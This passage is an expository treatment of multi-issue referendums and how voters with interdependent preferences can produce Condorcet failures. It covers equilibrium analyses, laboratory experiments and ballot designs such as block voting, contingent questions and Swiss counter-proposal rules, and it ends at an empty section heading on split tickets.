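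A separable voter's last choice is always the complement of her favourite, so she casts the same ballot whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. With two issues, a voter with interdependent preferences always casts a different ballot as a pessimist than as an optimist. In the parking vote, Dave and Mike rank 00 last, so as pessimists they would vote 11, while Pete would still vote 00, and both proposals would pass. The college would avoid the Condorcet loser, but all three voters would prefer the garage alone.

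If everyone votes pessimistically, the result is never the last choice of a majority, because anyone who ranks it last voted against it on every issue. But pessimism can turn a good result into a bad one. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

- 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 00 ≻ 11
- 11 ≻ 01 ≻ 00 ≻ 10
- 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01

If the voters each mark the ballot to match their favourite outcome, the result is 11, the first choice of two of them. If they vote pessimistically, their ballots are 00, 01 and 10, and the result is 00, the Condorcet loser.

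Voters might instead assume that everything else will stay as it is, as the respondents do in Lacy's survey model. If they did, all three roommates would vote for every purchase, because each prefers any single purchase to none. Every purchase would then pass, which is the outcome all three rank last.

### What published results can reveal

If people voted on each issue according to their favourite bundle, the published totals can sometimes rule out a failure. Suppose the team passes with 80 percent of all voters and the stadium with 75 percent. Then 20 percent did not support the team and 25 percent did not support the stadium, so at least 55 percent voted for both. The result is therefore a majority's favourite bundle and the Condorcet winner, however interdependent anyone's preferences are. With more issues, the same holds if the shares of voters who did not support the winning side on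 each issue add up to less than 50 percent.

Close results on measures that might be linked are more suspicious. Two remedies for the same problem may both fail narrowly, like the parking proposals, or both pass, like the pool and the tennis court. A measure may also pass without the one meant to accompany it, as when voters approve longer prison sentences but not new prisons.

Results that merely look inconsistent are weaker evidence because different majorities can pass different measures without any individual voter being inconsistent, as the 1993 votes in Congress show. For example, the Los Angeles Times wrote in *Outcomes on State Propositions Yield Paradoxes and Contradictions* (1996) that voting on the 15 measures in California's 1996 election seemed "fraught with contradiction and paradox", but such results can occur even when each voter is consistent.

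Vote totals alone are not enough to confirm a failure. In the parking vote, each proposal got one yes and two noes. The ballots 11, 00 and 00 would give the same totals, but then two of the three voters would have got their first choice. Individual ballots would distinguish these two cases. But the roommates and the voters with additive preferences cast identical ballots, so telling them apart requires asking voters how they compare the result with other bundles. After the parking vote, it would be enough to ask whether they would rather have had the garage alone than neither proposal, and Dave and Mike would say yes.

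## How to vote when the right vote depends on other outcomes

A vote on an issue affects the result only when the other votes on that issue are tied. A voter with interdependent preferences should therefore ask how the other issues would go if this one were tied, which can be quite different from how they are likely to go. If enough people reason this way, two measures that almost everyone wants can both fail.

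### The exposure problem

In 2006 Californians voted on two measures to fund transport. Proposition 1A reserved petrol taxes for transport projects, and 1B authorised $20 billion in bonds. Ahn and Oliveros imagine a voter who likes either measure alone but, given the state's finances, would rather have neither than both. Voting yes on 1A helps her if 1B fails but harms her if 1B passes.

They call this a political exposure problem, by analogy with auctions. When a seller auctions two items separately, a bidder who wants them only as a pair has to bid on both and risks paying for just one. Similarly, a voter who wants two measures only together risks getting just one when she votes yes on both.

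In their model, an odd number of voters decide each issue by a separate majority vote. Each voter knows what every bundle is worth to her and how common each kind of voter is, but not what the bundles are worth to any other voter. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only her own way of voting.

If a voter wants an issue to pass whatever happens to the other issues, she should vote for it, as an earlier section showed. De Sinopoli and Meroni (2017) prove in *A concept of sincerity for combinatorial voting* that no other advice is safe against everything the other voters might do. On any issue where her preference depends on the other outcomes, voting yes is better for some combinations of other people's votes, and voting no is better for others.

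If she knows what the others want, she can sometimes also predict the outcome on one issue and use it to decide her vote on another. Suppose three people vote on the team and the stadium. Two have the stadium voter's ranking, 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01, and the third ranks the bundles 00 ≻ 11 ≻ 01 ≻ 10. The first two want the team whether or not the stadium is built, so it will pass. Given a team, all three want the stadium, so all three should vote for it. When no outcome can be predicted this way, a voter has to consider how likely each outcome is.

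### Why two popular measures can both fail

Ahn and Oliveros give an example with three kinds of voter. The shares below are one choice of numbers that fits it.

| Voters | Share | Value of 11 | Value of 10 | Value of 01 | Value of 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want both | 98% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Want neither | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Want only the first | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone wants both measures and slightly prefers neither to one alone. Suppose there are 1,001 voters, and everyone in the large group plans to vote yes on both. Both measures would then pass easily. Nora, who belongs to that group, checks whether she should vote for the first measure:

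1. Her vote on the first measure matters only if the other 1,000 people split 500 to 500 on it.
2. Only people who want neither measure vote against the first, so 500 of the others must be of that kind.
3. The remaining 500 vote for the first measure. Each of them probably wants both, but has about a 1 percent chance of wanting only the first. The chance that none of the 500 wants only the first is about 0.6 percent.
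4. If even one of them does, at most 499 of the other voters support the second measure, and it fails even with Nora's vote.
5. So if her vote decides the first measure, the second almost certainly fails. She is choosing between 10, which is worth nothing to her, and 00, which is worth 0.05. She should vote no.

If the second measure is tied, however, 500 of the others want both measures, and the rest are split roughly evenly between the two small groups. The first measure then gets about 750 votes and passes, so Nora should still vote yes on the second.

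But the rest of her group can reason the same way. If they all vote 01, the first measure loses their 500 votes in that case, gets only about 250, and fails. Nora is then better off voting no on the second measure too. A tie on the first measure still implies that the second fails, so she has no reason to support the first again. Once the whole group votes no on both, nobody gains by changing. Ahn and Oliveros report that this is the only equilibrium in a large election. Both measures fail, although 11 is the first choice of 98 percent of voters and therefore the Condorcet winner.

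Suppose Nora's group values 00 at zero instead of 0.05. A single measure passing is then no worse for them than neither passing, so a yes vote might help them and can't hurt them. They vote yes on both, and both pass. In a large enough electorate, even a very small preference for 00 over a single measure can lead them to vote no. With 1,001 voters, valuing 00 at 0.01 would be enough to make Nora vote no on the first measure.

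### How a voter could work out what a tie implies

In a large electorate, ties on two issues at once are much rarer than a tie on one. A voter can therefore take the issues one at a time. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the team passes if the vote on the stadium is tied. With the team as the first issue, she should vote for the stadium when

$$\alpha\,[u(11) - u(10)] + (1-\alpha)\,[u(01) - u(00)] > 0.$$

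If the stadium is worth 3 to her with a team and −1 without one, she should vote for it when $\alpha$ is above one quarter.

Ahn and Oliveros also show how $\alpha$ depends on the way people vote. If the stadium vote is tied, equal numbers voted for and against it, however popular the stadium is in the population. The team's expected share of the vote is then the average of its share among stadium supporters and its share among stadium opponents. The team almost certainly passes if this average is above one half and almost certainly fails if it is below.

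Suppose that 70 percent of people plan to vote for the stadium. Of these, 60 percent also plan to vote for the team, compared with 30 percent of the stadium's opponents. The team then has 51 percent support and should narrowly pass in a large electorate. If the stadium vote is tied, however, the team's expected support is only 45 percent. The stadium voter should therefore vote against the stadium, even though she expects the city to get the team. She could not learn this from an ordinary poll that reports each issue separately.

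### How much the result depends on certainty about the electorate

The tie that Nora worries about has a probability of less than one in $10^{702}$. This need not matter in itself, because her vote has no effect unless there is a tie. But it makes her conclusion extremely sensitive to any doubt about the shares in the table.

Suppose she allows a one-in-a-million chance that she has misjudged the electorate and that half the voters actually want both measures while half want neither. In that electorate, a 500–500 split has a probability of about 2.5 percent. If her vote were decisive, it would almost certainly be because the electorate was split this way. Both measures would then be tied, and voting yes on both would pass both. As long as the rest of her group votes yes on both, she should too.

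De Sinopoli and Meroni reach a more favourable conclusion by assuming a different cause of ties. Everyone in their model knows everyone else's preferences, and a voter might be pivotal only because others sometimes mismark their ballots. Mistakes on one issue are independent of those on another, so a voter can infer nothing about the vote on the team from a tie on the stadium.

A vote is *issue sincere* if, on each issue, the voter chooses the answer she prefers given the outcomes she expects on the other issues. In large elections, such votes can sustain an outcome in equilibrium if and only if it is a *local Condorcet winner*, a bundle that beats every bundle that differs from it on one issue. A Condorcet winner beats every other bundle, so it meets this condition, and some equilibrium selects it.

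Other equilibria may exist, though. In Nora's electorate, 11 and 00 are both local Condorcet winners, so if people expect both measures to fail, they will vote no on both, and both will fail. Even if every voter has the same ranking, 00 ≻ 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 01, voting yes on both is an equilibrium, because each voter prefers 11 to passing either measure alone.

Real voters know less about one another than either model assumes. For most of them, a tie on the stadium would mainly be a sign that they had misjudged its popularity. The implications for the team depend on whether the same people support both, so the mistake-based model is too optimistic for closely linked measures. Nora's example, however, requires her to be more confident about the electorate than any poll could justify.

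### Equilibria and unpredictable results

Ahn and Oliveros prove that an equilibrium exists if voters could have any combination of values for the bundles, or if the issues are complements for everyone. For any one voter, each issue passes whatever she does, fails whatever she does, or depends on her vote. Two issues therefore give only nine cases, and the probabilities of those cases are enough to evaluate a strategy. This reduces the problem to one that a standard fixed-point theorem can solve.

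When every combination of values is possible, sincere voting is not an equilibrium. A sincere ballot depends only on a voter's favourite bundle, but her best ballot also depends on how much better or worse the other bundles are. Whatever the chance that the second measure passes, some people whose favourite is 11 (both measures pass) have little to gain from the first measure if the second passes and a lot to lose if it fails, so their best vote on the first measure is no.

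In some electorates, nobody can predict the result even with full knowledge of how common each preference is. Suppose that each of these four rankings is held by just under a quarter of the voters:

- 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01
- 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 11
- 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 10
- 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00

Whichever outcome voters all confidently expected, their votes would produce a different one. If they expected 11, about three-quarters of them would want the first issue to fail, because they prefer 01 to 11. If they expected 01, about three-quarters would want the second issue to fail too. If they expected 00, they would pass the first issue, and if they expected 10, they would pass the second, which leads back to 11.

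This argument assumes that a forecast still holds when the vote is tied, but Nora's case shows that it may not. Ahn and Oliveros prove the result without that assumption. In every equilibrium, each issue's chance of passing stays away from both 0 and 1, however large the electorate. With separable preferences, by contrast, the outcome of a large election is almost certain unless opinion on an issue is split exactly in half.

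### When the Condorcet winner is safe

The positive results cover two issues. Suppose all voters regard the issues as complements and know that the others do too, and that the majority's preference on each issue is the same whether the other passes or fails. Ahn and Oliveros prove that in this case the Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only possible result of a large election. The same holds if all voters regard the issues as substitutes.

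Suppose 11 is the Condorcet winner. A majority wants the first issue to pass even if the second fails. Because the issues are complements, these voters also want the first to pass if the second does, so they can vote for it without guessing whether the second will pass. The same is true of the second issue, so both pass.

Complementarity is therefore not enough by itself, and a majority on each issue must also have a preference that does not depend on the outcome of the other. When this condition holds, sincere voting also selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Nora's electorate does not meet it, since most voters want the first measure only if the second passes. An organiser can check for this kind of dependence by asking people whether they would want each measure if the other failed.

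A Condorcet winner can still win where that condition does not hold. It is enough that, in equilibrium, if one of the issues were tied, the other would be decided as it is in the winning bundle. Unless a majority comparison is exactly tied, a Condorcet loser cannot be the near-certain result of a large election, but Ahn and Oliveros leave open whether it can sometimes win.

### How people vote in the laboratory

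*Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda* (Grandi, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 147 people voted on two issues in groups of seven. Each participant saw only her own payoffs for the four possible outcomes. There were four such votes, followed by five in which people could revise their ballots.

In the first vote, everyone had separable preferences, so no one needed to guess. Even so, 7.5 percent of participants voted against their own interest on both issues and another 17.7 percent on one, which means about one answer in six was a mistake.

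In the other three votes, everyone was assigned preferences like those of the voter in the first section who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons together, with the ranking 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 10. Voting yes on longer sentences is a gamble for her. If her vote decides that issue, yes leads to her best or worst outcome, and no leads to one of the two in between. Her choice on new prisons is easier, because yes leads to her best or third-best outcome and no to her second-best or worst. Yes is therefore better if she has no idea how the vote on sentences will go.

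Most participants chose the better answer on the easier issue. On the other issue, between 63 and 82 percent took the gamble, depending on the election. Grandi and colleagues call this optimistic voting, but they warn that some people may simply have found their favourite outcome in the table and voted for it on both issues, which produces the same ballot. Some participants were evidently weighing the risk, though, because more people gambled when the best outcome paid relatively more.

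The one-shot votes cannot show whether people reason as Nora does, because participants would have needed to know how common different preferences were to infer anything from a tie. Ballots from real referendums are also hard to use for this, because a no vote on the stadium could come from someone who wants it but expects the team to fail, or from someone who never wanted it.

The votes with revisions are more informative, because people saw the tally after each round and could tell when they had been pivotal. Pivotal participants who could have improved the result by switching changed their votes in 200 of 432 cases, or 46 percent. Those who could only have made the result worse for themselves changed in 36 percent of cases, and people who were not pivotal and had not got their best outcome changed in 35 percent. Participants who could have gained therefore switched more often than the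 others, but more than half the time they kept their votes, and many other people switched without an obvious reason. People who vote this erratically are unlikely to follow the five steps of Nora's argument.

### Letting people revise their votes

Letting voters revise their votes gives them some of the information they lack in a simultaneous ballot. In the parking vote, Dave, Mike and Pete first vote 10, 01 and 00, and both proposals fail. Suppose they see the tally and may change their votes one at a time. If Dave goes first, he votes for the garage as well, since he prefers the garage alone to nothing. The result is now 01, the Condorcet winner, and nobody can improve on it by changing one vote. If Mike goes first, he votes for the price rise, and the result settles at 10 instead. Dave and Mike prefer either result to 00, but which result the college gets depends on who revises first.

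The experiment by Grandi and colleagues produced a similar pattern. Groups of three, five or seven voted repeatedly until the same result occurred three times, with a limit of 12 rounds. Average payoffs rose between the first and last rounds in four of the five elections and stayed the same in the fifth, which agrees with the simulations by Bowman and colleagues. Revision did not make groups better at finding the Condorcet winner, however:

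| Election | Groups choosing the Condorcet winner in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 49% |
| 6 | 24% | 24% |
| 7 | 52% | 29% |
| 8 | 29% | 18% |

The ninth election had no Condorcet winner. Grandi and colleagues think the higher payoffs came mostly from groups escaping bad results. The researchers chose the preferences to make coordination difficult, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary votes.

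Revision may also never settle. Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, give an example with three voters who know the current tally and change one answer at a time:

- Voter 1: 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00
- Voter 2: 00 ≻ 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 10
- Voter 3: 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01

| Step | Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Result | Who then gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
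| Start | 01, 00, 10 | 00 | Voter 1 adds a yes on the first issue |
| 1 | 11, 00, 10 | 10 | Voter 2 adds a yes on the second issue |
| 2 | 11, 01, 10 | 11 | Voter 1 withdraws her yes on the first issue |
| 3 | 01, 01, 10 | 01 | Voter 2 withdraws her yes on the second issue |

The fourth change restores the original ballots. At each step only one voter can gain by changing her ballot, so a different order of turns would not break the cycle. The majorities form the same cycle as in the unpredictable electorate above, and again there is no local Condorcet winner where the process could stop.

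Kavner and colleagues prove that voters deciding yes-or-no issues always eventually stop revising their votes if their preferences follow a common order, where what a voter wants on each issue depends only on earlier ones. The team and the stadium meet this condition if everyone's view on the team doesn't depend on the stadium. Votes on the team settle first, and then each voter knows what she wants on the stadium.

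Uncertainty about the tally can also help prevent cycles. Suppose voters know the tally only roughly, and change a vote only if the change could help and could not hurt under any tally they consider possible. A stadium voter who cannot tell whether the team is ahead will then not change her stadium vote. Kavner and colleagues prove that revision always ends if voters are less uncertain about the issue they are changing than about the others. In their simulations, cycles were common when voters knew the exact tally and almost disappeared when they did not. More uncertainty made the process end sooner but reduced the improvement over the first round.

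A committee could use this method with a show of hands, and a series of opinion polls might serve a similar purpose before a referendum. The organiser would need to limit the number of rounds in case the votes keep cycling. If voters know which round is the final one, whoever revises last can have a decisive advantage. In the cycle above, stopping after voter 1's second change gives her 01, her favourite outcome, while allowing one more change gives voter 2 her favourite.

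## How to put linked issues on a ballot

Organisers can avoid many of the failures described in the last few sections by letting people vote on linked issues together, as a single contest among bundles, and on everything else separately. This keeps the ballot short and still elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, provided the groups are well chosen and the votes within each group are counted head to head.

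### Finding the blocks

A *block* is a group of issues that voters decide in one contest. The organiser wants the smallest blocks that are separable sets for nearly every voter. There is only one best division. If two different divisions both have blocks that are separable for every voter, then by the intersection rule proved earlier, the overlaps between their blocks are separable too. Those overlaps form a division at least as fine as either original.

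In practice, an organiser can find the blocks as follows:

1. List the issues. If a budget or law makes some combinations impossible, put the issues involved in the same block.
2. For each pair that might be linked, survey voters about each issue under both outcomes of the other, and correct for inconsistent answers.
3. Join two issues if too many voters to ignore link them. Issues joined directly or through a chain form a block.
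4. Test each block as a whole by asking people to choose between two of its bundles under different outcomes on the issues outside it. If many answers change, add the issue that changed them.
5. Give every remaining issue an ordinary yes-or-no question.

The fourth step is needed for voters like the one choosing a dessert. If other people's preferences put syrup and milk in one block, her ranking of the options in that block depends on the ice cream, so the ice cream has to be added to the block.

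Chains of linked issues can make blocks too large. If some voters link the team to the stadium, others link the stadium to a new road, and others link the road to a housing estate, all four measures end up in one block with 16 bundles. The organiser may then have to ignore the weakest link or postpone a measure.

### Why the Condorcet winner wins every block

Suppose every block is a separable set for every voter, and some bundle $c$ is the Condorcet winner. For any block $B$, let $c_B$ be the outcome of $c$ on $B$, and let $y$ be any other outcome on $B$.

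A majority prefers $c$ to the bundle that has $y$ on the block and matches $c$ everywhere else. Since the block is a separable set, those voters prefer $c_B$ to $y$ whatever the outcomes on the other issues, so $c_B$ beats $y$ within the block. This holds for every $y$, so $c_B$ is the Condorcet winner of its block.

Lang and Xia prove a more general version, in which preferences on a block may also depend on blocks already decided. The converse fails even when every block is a single issue. In the earlier vote on a pool and a library, each project won its own contest, but four of the five voters preferred having neither project to having both.

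Lang and Xia's results also imply that the overall result can be the Condorcet loser only if every block elects its own Condorcet loser. So if every voter's preference on even one yes-or-no issue is separable, and that issue is decided by majority, the overall result cannot be the Condorcet loser.

A few voters with linked preferences do little harm. Suppose the Condorcet winner gets at least 55 percent in every head-to-head vote, and a block $B$ is not separable for 4 percent of voters. Then at least 51 percent still prefer $c_B$ to each alternative regardless of the other blocks. The number of linked voters an organiser can ignore in step 3 therefore depends on how close the vote is likely to be.

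### Five measures on two small ballots

Suppose a town votes on a team, a stadium, a pool, an ice rink and a library. In a survey, many people say they want the stadium only if there is a team, and many say they want two of the other three buildings but fear the cost of running all three. Hardly anyone links the team or the stadium to the other three buildings. The town can therefore hold one contest with four bundles for the team and stadium and another with eight for the pool, rink and library, instead of a single contest with 32.

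Suppose that three people vote:

| Voter | Team and stadium | Pool, rink and library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 ≻ 10 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 | 110 ≻ 101 ≻ 011 ≻ … |
| 2 | 01 ≻ 00 ≻ 11 ≻ 10 | 011 ≻ 101 ≻ 110 ≻ … |
| 3 | 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ≻ 11 | 101 ≻ 110 ≻ 011 ≻ … |

In the second block, everyone ranks any single building next, then no buildings, and finally all three.

If voters decide sincerely issue by issue, the team fails and everything else passes. The town gets a stadium without a team and all three of the other buildings, a combination nobody wants. If they vote by block instead, comparing bundles head to head, 00 (no stadium and no team) wins the first contest and 101 (the pool and the library) wins the second, so the town builds only the pool and the library.

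This result is the only possible Condorcet winner, and it is the Condorcet winner if all three voters care more about the first block than about anything in the second. In that case, any bundle with a different outcome on the team and stadium loses to it on the first block, and any bundle that differs only in the second block loses to it there.

Grouping saves more on longer ballots. Ten issues in five pairs make 20 bundles to consider instead of 1,024.

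### Choosing a ballot for each block

The table shows how many entries each kind of ballot requires.

| Ballot | Two issues | Three issues | $b$ issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all bundles | 4 | 8 | $2^b$ |
| Approve or reject each bundle | 4 | 8 | $2^b$ |
| Yes-no voting | 2 | 3 | $b$ |
| Contingent questions | 3 | 7 | $2^b-1$ |
| Conditional approval | 2 to 4 | 3 to 12 | $b$ to $b \times 2^{b-1}$ |

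**Ranking all bundles** lets voters express any preference within the block. Counting is easy for small blocks, with 6 head-to-head comparisons for two issues and 28 for three. The main drawback is the effort it takes voters to rank every bundle. The majorities may also form a cycle, so the organiser must announce in advance how to break one.

Simplifying the ballot loses much of the benefit. If the three voters above named only their favourite bundle, both contests would end in three-way ties. Printing only some of the bundles shortens the list but gives whoever chooses them power over the result.

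**Approving bundles** is easier. Each voter ticks every bundle she finds acceptable, and the one with the most ticks wins. But she cannot show which of her approved bundles she likes best, and the result depends on how many bundles each voter approves. If the three voters each approve their top two bundles in the second block, 101 wins with three approvals. If they each approve their top three, 101, 110 and 011 tie.

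Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn proposed a shorter version, *yes-no voting*, in 1993. A voter marks yes on issues that must pass and no on issues that must fail, and leaves the rest blank. Her ballot counts as approval of every bundle that matches her marks.

With two issues, there are 15 possible sets of one or more approved bundles, but yes-no voting can express only nine. The six it cannot express include "both or neither" and "exactly one", which are typical wishes of people who see issues as complements or substitutes. These are the voters who make a block necessary. For example, someone who would accept longer prison sentences and new prisons together, or neither, would have to leave both questions blank to approve both outcomes, and that would also approve longer sentences alone.

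**Contingent questions** let voters give a separate answer on a later issue for each outcome of the earlier ones. For two proposals, *Trouble in Direct Democracy* suggests asking voters whether to approve the first, whether to approve the second if the first passes, and whether to approve the second if the first fails. Officials count the votes on the first question, then the votes on whichever of the other two applies.

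This works well for the team and the stadium if nobody's view on the team depends on the stadium. Everyone can then answer all three questions without guessing, and the Condorcet winner wins if there is one. The number of questions grows more slowly if each issue depends only on the one before it. Five such issues need nine questions instead of 31.

When voters' preferences on each issue depend on the outcome of the other, the order of the questions can change the result. In the parking vote, asking about the price rise first produces the garage alone (01), and asking about the garage first produces the price rise alone (10). Dave still has to guess the outcome of the second question when he answers the first.

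Even with a one-way link, people may have reason to vote dishonestly. Lang and Xia prove this with an example like the following:

- Voter 1: 11 ≻ 01 ≻ 10 ≻ 00
- Voter 2: 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 01 ≻ 00
- Voter 3: 01 ≻ 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 11

If everyone votes honestly, the first issue passes and the second then fails. Voter 1 gets 10, her third choice. If she votes against the first issue instead, it fails, all three voters then want the second, and she gets 01. Her own preferences are separable, but she gains from voting dishonestly because it changes how the other two vote on the second issue.

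Separate votes held one after another collect similar answers and depend on the order in the same way. If people vote sincerely, leaving just one issue until the results on all the others are announced is enough to avoid the Condorcet loser. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang show in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* that when voters know one another's preferences and plan ahead, the winner can be near the bottom of everyone's ranking, whatever the order of the votes.

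**Conditional approval ballots** let each voter choose which links to mention. Mike, for example, could approve the garage unconditionally, and approve the price rise only if the garage fails. Amanatidis, Lampis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule*, study the simplest way to count such ballots. For each bundle, the *conditional minisum rule* counts how often a voter disapproves of the result on an issue, given the results on the issues she linked to it. The bundle with the lowest total wins. In the parking vote, the totals are:

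| Bundle | Dave | Mike | Pete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The garage alone wins, and it is also the Condorcet winner.

The rule can produce a very bad result when voters find two bundles acceptable but strongly prefer one. In Nora's electorate, 98 percent want both measures and slightly prefer neither to just one. Suppose they honestly approve each measure if the other passes and disapprove of it if the other fails. Both 11 and 00 then satisfy them completely, so the other 2 percent decide. If those voters cast plain ballots for their favourites, then for every 100 voters 00 has a total of 1 and 11 has a total of 3, so both measures fail. Nora's group could prevent this by approving each measure if the other passes and approving nothing if the other fails, but they could then no longer show that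 they prefer neither measure to just one.

### How hard conditional ballots are to count

With $m$ issues and $d$ options for each, there are $d^m$ bundles to check. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no counting method can reduce that exponent by any fixed percentage in all cases. Even when every issue is yes-or-no and each voter's preference on any issue depends on at most one other issue, finding the winner is NP-hard, meaning no fast general method is known.

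Two restrictions make counting fast. One applies to yes-or-no issues and limits the conditions voters may set. A voter may approve an issue on condition that a group of other issues all pass, or want it to fail on condition that they all fail. For example, she could ask for a park only if the city also builds footpaths around it.

This suits complements but excludes Dave, who wants the garage only if the price rise fails. Reversing the second question to "Should we leave out the garage?" would solve his problem. But reversing questions does not work for three issues that are all substitutes for one another. Whichever questions the organiser reverses, at least two will be either both reversed or both unchanged, and those two will still be substitutes.

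The other restriction limits the pattern of links. Each issue may depend on at most one other, each voter's links must all involve a few key issues, and voters together may use only a fixed number of patterns. An organiser could enforce this by printing a short menu of patterns.

An organiser who has already found small blocks avoids these problems. The totals for different blocks add up, so officials can find the best bundle in each block on its own. In the five-issue example, they would check 12 bundles.

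For two issues with a one-way link, three contingent questions are probably the best choice. If the link runs both ways, ranking four bundles is only a little work for voters, and they don't have to guess how the other issue will be decided. With three issues, ranking all eight bundles may be about as much as voters can manage, and approving bundles is a reasonable alternative. Conditional approval is more useful for larger blocks of issues.

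### Rival measures in Switzerland and California

Switzerland uses a linked ballot when Parliament answers a popular initiative with a counter-proposal. Under the Swiss constitution (1999), people vote on both at once and may say yes to both. In a third question, they say which they prefer if both pass. The Political Rights Act, reproduced by Omnilex, requires officials to count each question separately and ignore blank answers.

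The two proposals cannot both take effect, so only three results are possible. The three questions are the head-to-head votes between the initiative, the counter-proposal and current law. If only the popular vote counts, the Condorcet winner wins whenever there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, the third question may have no effect. For example, if the initiative beats current law and the counter-proposal loses to current law, the initiative passes even if most people prefer the counter-proposal to the initiative.

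Constitutional changes also need a majority of the cantons. If the people and the cantons disagree on the third question, officials under the Swiss constitution add each proposal's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantons, and the higher total wins. An initiative with 52 percent of the people and 45 percent of the cantons would lose to a counter-proposal with 48 and 55.

In March 2026 Swiss voters considered two proposals to protect the use of cash. According to Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026), 45.61 percent supported the initiative and 73.39 percent the counter-proposal. Only one passed, so the tie-break question did not matter. The two figures add up to 119 percent, so at least about 19 percent of voters must have said yes to both. If the ballot had allowed only one yes, those voters would have had to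 give up one of the proposals they supported.

California resolves conflicts between ballot measures without a third question. Under its constitution, if two measures pass and their provisions conflict, those of the measure with more yes votes prevail. A measure can therefore prevail even when a majority of voters prefers the other. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters would accept either measure but prefer A, 10 accept only B, and 35 oppose both. A gets 55 yes votes and B gets 65, so B prevails. Supporters of A could prevent this by voting against B, but if A then failed, they would get neither.

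The clause also applied to two campaign finance measures, Propositions 68 and 73, that Californians passed in June 1988. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they were competing schemes and that only Proposition 73, which had received more votes, could take effect.

### Single-subject rules

Many American states also limit what a single measure may contain. California's constitution bars initiatives that cover more than one subject, and its courts ask whether the parts are reasonably related to a common purpose. In 1999 the state's Supreme Court removed an initiative from the ballot because it covered both legislators' pay and the drawing of electoral districts.

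As the 2004 survey showed, a common subject is a poor guide to whether voters link two provisions. In *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert argued that courts should instead let a measure combine provisions on which voters have interdependent preferences, and require separate votes when preferences are separable. This would stop drafters from attaching an unpopular provision to an unrelated popular one, while letting voters decide on linked policies together.

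In *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka doubted that judges could find out whether voters' preferences are separable, so the test would leave judges much of the discretion it was supposed to remove. Conditional survey questions could supply some evidence, but courts would need to commission them before the election and decide how much interdependence is enough. When half the electorate links two policies and half does not, either ruling will leave many voters unable to express what they want.

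Interdependence also does not always justify a single yes-or-no vote, which offers only 11 and 00. Such a vote may suit complements, but it works badly for substitutes. If the college combined its two parking proposals into one measure, Dave and Mike would vote for it because they prefer both to neither. The measure would pass, although all three voters prefer the garage alone. A court that applied Cooter and Gilbert's test would therefore also need to know whether the issues are complements or substitutes. A block ballot avoids this problem because it offers every combination.

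### The danger of bundling unrelated issues

Putting unrelated issues in the same block wastes voters' effort, but the Condorcet winner still wins if voters rank every bundle and officials compare the bundles head to head. Putting unrelated measures in a package that voters can only accept or reject is more dangerous.

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) studies packages of measures put to a single vote. It assumes that voters have separable preferences and care equally about every issue. In one example, five voters' favourite outcomes are 111, 101, 110, 100 and 000, where 1 means a measure passes and 0 means it fails. The first three voters like at least two of the three measures, so the package passes by three votes to two. But only two voters support the second measure, and only two support the third.

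A lopsided vote on a package does not prove that the package was good or bad. Suppose seven people vote on a package of nine measures, and everyone rejects it because each likes only four of them. Their 28 approvals could still be split evenly among seven of the measures, giving each of those measures four supporters. The unanimous vote would then block seven measures that a majority wants.

Splitting a package in two is not always a solution. Suppose three of seven voters support only the first half, three support only the second, and all six narrowly oppose the whole. The seventh supports everything. The package fails by six votes to one, but each half passes by four to three. In simulations with random preferences and random splits, Jones and colleagues found that splitting reversed the whole result in about 3 to 9 percent of cases.

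Packages formed at random are slightly beneficial on average. Jones and colleagues score a result from −1, if everyone loses on every issue, to 1, if everyone wins on every issue. If $n$ voters toss a coin for each of $m$ issues, the expected score of one package is about

$$\frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With 101 voters and 101 issues, the expected score is about 0.006 for a vote on a single package and about 0.08 for issue-by-issue voting. Randomly dividing the package into $k$ smaller ones multiplies the expected score by about $\sqrt{k}$, as long as the smaller packages are still fairly large.

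The results are much worse if someone who opposes the majority on every issue chooses the packages. Jones and colleagues tested this with answers to 11 policy questions in a 2020 survey of American voters. They formed 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and searched all the ways of dividing the issues into packages. In every committee, some division made most issues go against the majority. The worst division usually reversed seven or eight of the 11 results, and in one committee it reversed ten.

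These figures probably exaggerate the practical risk. The person choosing the packages knew every voter's preferences, and Jones and colleagues left out the four questions with the most agreement. They also excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which left only about a tenth of the original sample. A package that contains unpopular measures is also not always a mistake, since three of the voters in the five-voter example prefer the whole package to nothing.

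The organiser should have someone without a stake in the result, not a measure's sponsors, decide which measures to package together. That person should publish the survey evidence for each link between measures, and keep two measures separate unless the evidence shows that voters need to decide them together.

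## Split tickets and divided government when several offices are elected

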